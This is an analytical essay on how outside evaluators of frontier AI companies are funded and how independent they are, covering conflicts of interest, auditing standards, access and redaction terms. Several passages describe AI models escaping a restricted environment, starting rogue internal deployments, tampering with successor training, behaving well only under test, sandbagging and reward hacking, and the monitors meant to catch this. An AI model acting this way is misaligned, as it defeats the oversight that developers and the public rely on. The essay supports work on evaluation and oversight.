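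Defenders of evaluation can also say that no binding federal regime was available. Curi found general agreement in September that Washington was unlikely to act quickly, so without evaluation by permission, Anthropic would probably have had no embedded evaluation at all. That justifies accepting the invitation but not weak terms, since a company can bind itself by contract while it waits for a law.

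### Which objections count against a grant

Evaluators' lack of legal powers and METR's small size are reasons not to call the work oversight, but they are weak reasons not to fund it. Donors fund investigative journalists, who also lack legal powers. A donor should, however, expect a small team to sample a developer's conduct, not vouch for all of it.

The risk that a developer will withdraw access reduces the value of a grant. Suppose a donor pays for two years of work inside a company, and there is a 30% chance that the company ends the arrangement after one year. The donor should expect 1.7 years of work. That loss is modest if the staff can move on to public models or to another developer. The loss is greater if the company is most likely to end the arrangement when evaluators have found something serious, because the lost months would have been more valuable than the rest.

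Only false reassurance could make a grant harmful. In the earlier illustration, $5 million for new staff raised the chance of preventing a serious mistake by two percentage points. Suppose a binding law would prevent 30% of such mistakes. The grant would then do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of passing the law by more than about seven points (0.02 ÷ 0.30). One grant to an established evaluator seems very unlikely to have that large an effect. But if the law would prevent 80% of the mistakes, the threshold falls to 2.5 points, so donors who expect more from legislation have more reason to worry. These numbers are invented. The grant could also make the law more likely to pass, because evaluators' work inside a company shows legislators what they could require of all companies.

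Donors can reduce this risk cheaply by asking evaluators to correct exaggerated descriptions of their work, including flattering ones. Gyges complained that METR had not corrected the comparison with bank supervisors. Cotra's essay disputed talk of auditing nine days later, but only in a personal capacity.

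## The case for evaluators that sell their services

Gyges thought Anthropic should have hired a professional auditor, and some supporters of outside evaluation want to build a profession of such auditors. They accept that donations were a reasonable way to start, but they think companies should pay for checks on AI, as they pay accountants to check their books. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy has helped but is too unpredictable and too small to support a large field of evaluators.

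Companies can pay more than donors have. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, or about $400 million a year combined. The $71 million that donors recently committed to METR would last about two months at that rate.

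Fee income also grows with demand. A firm that sells evaluations can hire more people when more clients want them, whereas a nonprofit must first persuade a donor that the demand exists.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research took this route in January 2026, when it began to leave its fiscal sponsor and become a public benefit corporation. In *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (2026), it said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to keep up. Apollo thought that safety tools were far behind what the risks required, and that a company could more easily grow to the size needed. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

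Apollo set up a separate product team, whose first task was to monitor and control AI agents that write code. The team would sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, and later more widely. Those first customers could include the developers whose models Apollo evaluates. Apollo also planned to expand its research, and said philanthropy would still pay for some of that research and part of its governance work.

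To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of the three seats on its board for a "mission director", and it will reserve another when the board grows to six. These directors must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and they may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project. Mission directors will hold a third of the seats on either board, and Apollo announced no veto for them, so the other directors can outvote them. A mission director can still object, or resign in public, which might embarrass Apollo because its business depends on being trusted.

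Before Apollo became a company, donors gave it about $4.6 million in the grants listed earlier, so they had a stake in what happened to the methods they had funded. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property and bought it at that price. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on the original mission, for example by supporting research on scheming. This seems fair to past donors, although it does not show whether future grants will free up other money for the product.

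The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first round of investment, which also included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said its investors supported its mission, but did not disclose in its announcement how much they invested or what share of its income comes from developers. That share matters more than the legal form. If OpenAI accounted for 5% of Apollo's income, Apollo could afford to lose it as a client, but at 50% an unwelcome report might lead to many layoffs.

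### Accenture as evaluator and customer

Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic chose it as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture owns, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture helps many businesses and governments use AI, and Anthropic expects this experience to inform the evaluations.

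But Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture has deployed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, more widely than any other company. Anthropic said that, under an earlier partnership, the two companies would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design new AI products for clients. A report that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

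On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce, all in a personal capacity. The letter's first condition is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture doesn't meet this condition. Apollo wouldn't either if it sold enough of its monitoring product to OpenAI, where it is now one of the embedded evaluators.

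Anthropic has a looser test. In October it said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass, because its annual revenue is about $70 billion. Even if Accenture received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Accenture can afford to lose Anthropic's fees, but it may still want to protect a product it helps to sell.

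According to Stanciuc, Anthropic said that funding should come from a common pool or from governments, and that it was paying Accenture directly because neither source existed yet.

### Rules for a profession

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed plan for a paid auditing profession, came out in the same month as Apollo's conversion. It was written by researchers from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. It proposes that private auditors, either nonprofits or businesses, verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep access to non-public information and would examine whole companies as well as individual models.

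The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company.

- **Level 1** is roughly the best that evaluators do today. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.
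- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example those that have built a model within three months of the state of the art in the past year.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

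Every report would have to state the level of the audit. This would address the danger of false reassurance, since a developer could not easily present a level 1 audit as proof that it had hidden nothing. Audits would also lapse when their assumptions stopped being true, for instance after a major change to the model.

Several of the proposed rules on independence come from financial auditing. Auditors' pay could not depend on their findings, and lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audited. Others on the team would have to disclose any shares they held. Public registers would list auditors' conflicts of interest, and people who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Firms would have to keep audits strictly separate from consulting and other services.

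These rules are hard to apply in a field with so few experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest some exceptions. For example, someone who recently left a developer might work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it. That seems sensible, provided the lead auditor checks that person's work before approving it.

The proposed limit on income from a single client is a bigger problem, because there are few frontier developers to share the cost. In other industries the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Suppose an evaluator with an annual income of $20 million works for four developers. Under a 15% limit it could take $3 million from each, or $12 million in all, and would have to find the other $8 million elsewhere. Under a 10% limit it would have to find $12 million elsewhere.

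| Limit per client | Most that four developers can pay | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 million | $12 million |
| 15% | $12 million | $8 million |
| 25% | $20 million | nothing |

The paper suggests that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve companies outside the frontier. Apollo's sales to ordinary businesses could help it stay within a limit, and so could grants. A strict limit would give donors a lasting role even if evaluators charge for their work, because grants would let an evaluator accept fees without relying too much on any one developer.

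### What the AEF-1 standard requires

Evaluators have already begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The standard comes with a checklist, and METR used it for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

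Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must be free to choose their own methods. They must also publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose any conflicts that bear on the evaluation, including financial dependence on the developer. The standard relies more on disclosure than *Frontier AI Auditing* does.

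| Possible conflict | *Frontier AI Auditing* | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that depends on findings | Ban | Ban |
| Large income from one client | Limit, at a level still to be set | Disclosure |
| Moves between evaluator and developer | Cooling-off period in both directions | Question about simultaneous employment |

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows what the disclosure rule can reveal about an evaluator's funding. The policy allows Transluce to accept payments from developers for evaluations if it discloses them publicly, though Transluce has not yet carried out a paid evaluation. It took no money from developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue that year came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. A limit on client fees would not have covered these donations, even though the share from Anthropic employees was more than double the 15%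 benchmark.

The standard also has serious gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) pointed out that its question about employment covers only people who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, not those who have just left or hope to join. During METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed this, but could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

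AEF-1 also doesn't forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, so Anthropic could in principle control the firm that evaluates OpenAI. Bak-Coleman gave the example of Goodfire, an AI company that Anthropic invested in during 2025 and OpenAI chose as an embedded evaluator in November 2026. He found no evidence that Anthropic controlled Goodfire, and the standard would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still held one. Even so, a rival with a stake could have a motive to make the verdict too harsh, which would be no more useful to the public than a verdict that was too lenient.

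These gaps are easy to close, and a cooling-off period like the one in *Frontier AI Auditing* would close the first. Enforcing the rules is harder. Brundage and colleagues want a body that would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and be able to withdraw their credentials. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Avani Desai raised the same issue about the White House Accord in *Schellman CEO* (2026), asking "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is reasonable, although Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter requirements.

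### Whether the payer shapes the verdict

The main objection to paid evaluation is that developers will choose evaluators they expect to give favorable results, and evaluators will want to be chosen again. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment on factories in India.

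Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to have regular environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested another arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, while the rest kept the old one.

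The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward a favorable report or punish an unfavorable one. Other inspectors then did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

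Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues called that system "largely corrupted". Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

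This is strong evidence that professional auditors may lie when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It also shows that better incentives can fix much of the problem without replacing the whole profession. But the experiment tested central payment as part of a package that included random assignment and back-checks, so we can't tell how much central payment would have achieved alone. It therefore offers little support for a reform that changes only who pays the auditors.

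An evaluator's incentives also depend on who the client is. An insurer that would have to pay for an AI accident has good reason to want an accurate report, as does a hospital about to buy an AI system. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will create demand for audits. If these groups choose the auditor, payment could encourage honesty. The Gujarat result applies most directly to developers that choose and pay their own evaluators, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

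### What carries over to AI

The temptation exists in AI too. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. Publishing the report would cost it an expected $1.2 million in the first year alone (0.3 × $4 million). These figures are invented. Many evaluators would accept the loss because they care about the risk or their reputation, but the profession has to work even if some evaluators care mainly about money.

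Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. An inspector in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, take another reading and compare it with a legal limit. A second team with the same model and access can repeat some AI tests in much the same way. But without a settled standard, two honest reviewers could disagree about the same risk report, so a disagreement would not prove that either had been lenient.

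Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having separate auditors repeat some audits. These checks would reveal an evaluator that was consistently more generous than the others. If competent teams kept reaching very different conclusions, the checks could also show that the field was not yet ready to sell assurance.

Random assignment needs a large supply of auditors who can do the same job. AI has only a few, and they specialise. Apollo studies scheming and SecureBio tests for biological risk, and neither could do the other's work. If only METR and one other organisation can review a certain kind of risk report, a developer has a good idea of who will do it. For now, a pool might have to match evaluators to tasks by skill and rotate them where it can, which would give developers less opportunity to choose a friendly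 one.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants, and accurate reports probably reduced pollution partly because owners feared punishment. An AI developer that receives an honest but unfavourable report may carry on as before, and one that dislikes its assigned evaluator may refuse to give it access. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that pooled payment would improve AI evaluators' reports than that it would improve developers' behaviour.

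### Pooled payment

In a pooled system, developers contribute to a common fund, and someone else decides which evaluator examines which company. Tech Policy Press published one version, in which frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by convening its founding members and providing the initial money. The Forum could probably do this quickly, but it would be a poor choice to run the fund for long, because developers who jointly controlled the assignments could agree to favor lenient evaluators, even if no single company could choose its own.

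The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which supported Apollo, shows that developers will contribute to a shared pool. However, that fund gives fairly small research grants. A pool that paid for regular assessments of whole companies would need much more money, and developers would find its results much less welcome.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would move control further from the developers, but it would also concentrate a lot of power in the clearinghouse, which could keep out an inconvenient new evaluator by refusing accreditation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that its proposed oversight body draw money from varied sources and have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. A clearinghouse would need similar protection.

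Another weakness of a voluntary pool is that a developer can stop contributing. If five developers each paid $20 million a year and one left after a harsh report, the pool would lose a fifth of its income, and every evaluator would know why. Spreading that loss across the whole field is better than having one organisation bear it, but developers could still threaten to leave. Committing contributions several years in advance would reduce this threat further. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter wanted funding mechanisms that would make evaluators confident of staying funded after unflattering findings, and a long commitment would meet that condition better than an annual contract.

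Pooled payment also leaves the developer in control of access. An evaluator whose salary is safe may still soften a report to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues warned that auditors might think future work or continued access depended on favourable findings. They wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but in September of that year Anthropic was still paying an evaluator it had chosen itself.

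Donors may do more good by paying for back-checks than by helping to start a pool. A donor could pay a second team to repeat a sample of paid evaluations and publish any differences, provided that developers gave it the same access as the first. An evaluator has little commercial reason to pay a rival to repeat its work, and a developer with a favourable report has even less. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that philanthropists, companies, investors and insurers fund public assessments of auditors and their audits.

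## What developers let evaluators see and publish

A second team can repeat an evaluation only if the developer gives it access and lets it report its findings. In the early years, developers gave evaluators little access and little freedom to report. METR's predecessor tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and METR said in 2024 that it had had neither the right nor the duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect release decisions, and the team didn't have the access it needed for a proper evaluation. METR described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits.

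The agreements did not keep the work entirely secret, since the team published a report on the two models in March 2023. But if the team had found something alarming and the companies had objected to publication, it would have had to either break a contract or withhold the finding, even from the donors who were paying for the work.

### Testing models before release

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12 of them. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba after their release, without involving either company. METR did not need permission to publish those three reports, but it could not have warned anyone before the models were in use.

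When a developer cooperates, evaluators have usually tested the model through an API, which lets them send it prompts and read its answers without having a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues point out that this access reveals little about the systems around the model, such as the software that monitors a developer's own AI agents.

The developer also decides how long the tests can last, because it sets the release date. METR had relatively little time in 2025 to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more testing effort would have drawn better performance out of the models, so a rushed test can make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR concluded that testing before release, even when done well, is not enough to manage the risks.

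### The contract OpenAI offered in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) explains what the company asks of outside testers and includes excerpts from its contracts. By default, testers received models that OpenAI intended to release. When a test required more, OpenAI provided early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The chain of thought can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test when its answers alone might not.

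The rules on publication were much tighter. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and one excerpt from these required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing or disclosing anything. This let OpenAI veto a report or any conclusion in it. OpenAI said it reviewed publications to protect confidential information and check the facts, and it had approved METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, among others. Fact-checking is useful, but evaluators can correct errors without letting the company they are evaluating decide what gets published.

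According to the same excerpt, anything that testers produced with an unreleased model was confidential. Testers who found that a model was dangerous needed OpenAI's written permission to tell a government or the public before its release, when a warning would have been most useful. After the release, that part of the definition of confidential information no longer covered their results, but they still needed approval to publish.

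Another excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential. An evaluator bound by it could not have shown a donor what it had agreed to keep secret, and readers of its report could not have known what the contract had kept out of it. A third excerpt ended some of the confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would usually be well behind the most advanced ones.

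OpenAI offered to pay all of its testers, in money or in free use of its models, and said that payment never depended on the results. Some testers declined payment. The approval clause affected evaluators' freedom to publish more than payment did, because it applied equally to testers who were not paid.

### Why Apollo Research wants to start earlier

By 2026, evaluators were asking to see models long before they were finished. In September of that year, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that testing the final checkpoint comes too late. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, and the final one is roughly what the public receives.

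- **Developers use their models internally before releasing them.** A model with the wrong goals might start a rogue deployment inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, while outside testers were still waiting for their copy.
- **The danger depends on the company as well as the model.** A model is riskier if the company's monitors miss some of its activity, or if staff ignore the alarms. A tester who has only the model can observe neither.
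- **Models can often tell when someone is testing them.** A model may behave well because it recognises a test. Records of its training and everyday use give evaluators evidence from situations that nobody designed as tests.

Apollo's main example is the hacking of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted environment during internal testing. Apollo is right that testing the finished model could not have prevented this, because the damage would already have been done. Embedded evaluators might not have prevented it either, since a small team could have been studying a different experiment that week. The incident is a strong argument for earlier access, but it doesn't show how much of a developer's work a few people could cover.

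Apollo also wanted to become an embedded evaluator, and said it had spent the previous couple of months preparing for the role. But METR had warned in January 2025, well before any developer offered employee-like access, that models could be dangerous before release, so the argument doesn't depend on Apollo's interest in the work.

Charnock and colleagues give three reasons for developers to be wary of visiting evaluators. Visitors may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, they may uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and they take up employees' time. Developers can reduce the first problem by keeping visitors away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. To protect confidential information, METR sorts it into six levels and restricts knowledge of unreleased models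 to the researchers who work on them, who refer to the models by codename. The second worry deserves less sympathy, since finding improprieties is part of an evaluator's job.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer could refuse a request only if it gave the evaluators a specific reason. They also recommend continuous evaluation, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

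### What METR asks of developers

On 14 October 2026 METR published its approach to working with developers, together with a proposal for the assessments it wants to carry out. These would cover three subjects:

- **Alignment:** what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems.
- **Control:** whether the developer's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
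- **Acceleration:** how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress.

METR takes no payment for these assessments, and its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

METR lets developers redact non-public information from its reports. In return, it keeps the right to say whether a developer has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material. Apollo calls this kind of right "meta-transparency", which covers what evaluators may tell the public about the limits on their work, including evidence they were not shown. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts included no such right.

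The AI Evaluator Forum letter asked for a time-limited redaction process that protected only critical interests, such as customers' information, intellectual property and public safety. METR has accepted broader redaction as a compromise. It may have judged that it would be denied access if it insisted on the letter's terms, which would have been worse for the public than a report with gaps.

METR's last review on the old, less favourable terms was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a report that Anthropic had completed in August. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither. The reviewers said that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions.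 METR expected different terms in future.

A veto can influence a report even if the developer never uses it. Reviewers who know that a company can block their work may leave out a harsh sentence to save the rest, and nobody outside would notice. There is no sign that this happened in August, but readers should not have to rely on reviewers being willing to risk a veto.

### METR inside Anthropic

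The six METR employees who moved into Anthropic's offices in October received almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information would help people with bad intentions and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It would therefore show the information to evaluators, who would share their conclusions and supporting evidence with the public. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does.

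This is a reasonable way to handle real secrets, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard. But the more a company withholds, the more the public has to trust six people. Anthropic may redact any non-public information, which covers nearly everything the team can see and outsiders can't. Anthropic was entitled to make the heavy redactions in the team's November assessment, but METR could include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

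When only one team has access, its work is also hard for others to repeat. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If METR bases a judgement on records that only its staff have seen, other researchers can't check that judgement. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators would help most if at least two examined the same evidence.

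### The pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a different task.

Apollo Research has the largest documented pilot. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks. METR's project at Anthropic in March took one person three weeks, so Apollo's pilot involves many times more work, even if some of its team are part-time.

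Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align and control them. It will look at whether training encourages this, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI's staff used the models, and whether it would be detectable in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI will initially provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records, as well as access to researchers who can explain them.

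Transluce will spend six weeks on the narrower question of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. They cover a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from training and testing. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

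| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Systems | Almost the same as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A few models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
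| Contact with employees | Unclear | Free with pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Unclear |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None | None over the reports, but employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | None over the report, but no results about internal-only models |
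| Meta-transparency | METR may say whether Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo may explain the effect of redactions and of refusals to confirm a statement | Transluce may report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how limits affected its conclusions |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

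METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits and can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run. This freedom matters because a developer that chose every search could keep evaluators away from the most likely problems. But METR can search only that run, so it couldn't find a problem in another. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another test of its monitors. METR takes no payment for its work at OpenAI either.

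Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI says the main audience for this work is its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a donor should not count it as outside scrutiny to the same degree as the other three pilots.

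### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

The published terms give OpenAI less control than the veto described in some press accounts. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo will publish two reports that include its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. However, two of the restrictions work like a veto over part of a report.

The first covers models that OpenAI has not released. Transluce may study at least one of them, but may publish results only about released models. This undercuts much of Apollo's argument for working inside the company, which was based on the danger that models pose before their release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests catch deception in a released model but miss it in a newer internal one, it could publish only the result for the released model.

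Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. This is one of the best terms in any of the agreements because employees can't hide a finding from the directors who oversee them, though the directors may still withhold it from everyone else.

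The second restriction covers what employees tell Apollo. If a researcher mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule has a fair purpose, since employees can be mistaken. In this example, Apollo may also be able to find the gap in the monitoring records. But some of the most useful things an employee knows, such as why a team ignored a warning, may leave no record, and then OpenAI decides whether the public finds out. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

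How much a reader can learn from such a notice depends on how often the developer withholds harmless information. Suppose that one in ten of the facts an evaluator wants to publish would embarrass the developer, and that the developer withholds 60% of the embarrassing facts and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 facts, it withholds 6 embarrassing ones and 18 harmless ones, so the chance that a withheld fact is embarrassing is 25% (6 ÷ 24), compared with 10% for all the facts. If the developer withholds 60% of everything, the chance stays at 10%.

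The numbers are invented, but the scope of a developer's right to redact matters in practice. A narrow right leaves more evidence in the report and makes each redaction more suspicious, which discourages misuse. Under a broad right, a developer can hide bad news among many harmless redactions. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers, and that may be true of every redaction. Readers can't tell from the number of redactions, so it was more useful for METR to describe the missing evidence than to say only that some was missing.

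Evaluators also depend on their hosts in ways that their reports don't show. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who work on site and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce's team will use OpenAI's devices, and METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment. Companies commonly monitor their computers, so a developer could probably see which files an evaluator opened and guess what the report would criticise. Some supervision of visitors is sensible, and Charnock and colleagues suggest it as a way to protect trade secrets, but it would be better if it were not done by the people whose work is under review.

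### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable, and Apollo describes its work as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation with "scoped rules of access". The evaluators' own accounts therefore support the main criticism, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported two days after the announcement.

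Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could use OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. "Imagine being an 'employee'", Von Arx said, without Slack and allowed to discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

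OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, and that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and could use a set process to obtain statements from OpenAI about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

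The reply fairly defends starting small, but it doesn't answer the charge, because Altman could know what his own employees can see without an industry standard. If he had promised a six-week pilot with a few models, Transluce's terms would have looked generous, since a year earlier OpenAI's contracts had required the company's approval for every publication.

Anthropic's evaluators have wider access and no announced end date, but Anthropic can redact anything non-public. Apollo's agreement doesn't let OpenAI redact a finding only because it is unfavourable. Ideally an evaluator would have Anthropic's access, Apollo's protection against self-serving redactions, and Transluce's direct line to the board.

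### Employees who talk to evaluators

Access to Slack messages and conversations with staff matters because employees often know where the problems are. A new evaluator can read thousands of monitoring records without finding the one that worried an engineer. Von Arx said that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. But Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches its team and is not on the approved list. This may deter an employee who wants to report a manager's mistake.

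A company is entitled to act against employees who leak its secrets, and an evaluator that encouraged leaks would soon lose access at every company. But employees who are unsure what they are allowed to say might avoid evaluators altogether.

Clear rules could make this less likely, and in this respect even a restrictive agreement is better than none. An employee on Apollo's approved list knows that a conversation is allowed, which was much harder to know when all contact was informal. The list would help more if it covered everyone who works on a subject under evaluation, and if OpenAI promised in writing not to punish anyone for an honest answer.

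The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff, but it asks for protection against retaliation only for the evaluators, who can return to their own organisation if a developer removes them. OpenAI employees risk more because they could lose their jobs, and they have no such protection under the published terms.

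## Whether reliance on access has softened published findings

An evaluator that wants access again may soften its criticism of a developer even when its contract lets it publish freely. Outsiders can rarely detect this because they see only the criticism that was published. Most of the evidence comes from METR, which has admitted holding some things back but has also severely criticised a company that gave it access.

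### What METR left out in 2026

METR made the admission in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May and assessed the risk of rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

METR examined each company's internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and then wrote the company a confidential report. After each company chose which private facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments, but it did not need their approval to publish.

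A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved private information for the public report. The four companies METR names all stayed, but the public would not know if a fifth had joined and left after reading its confidential report.

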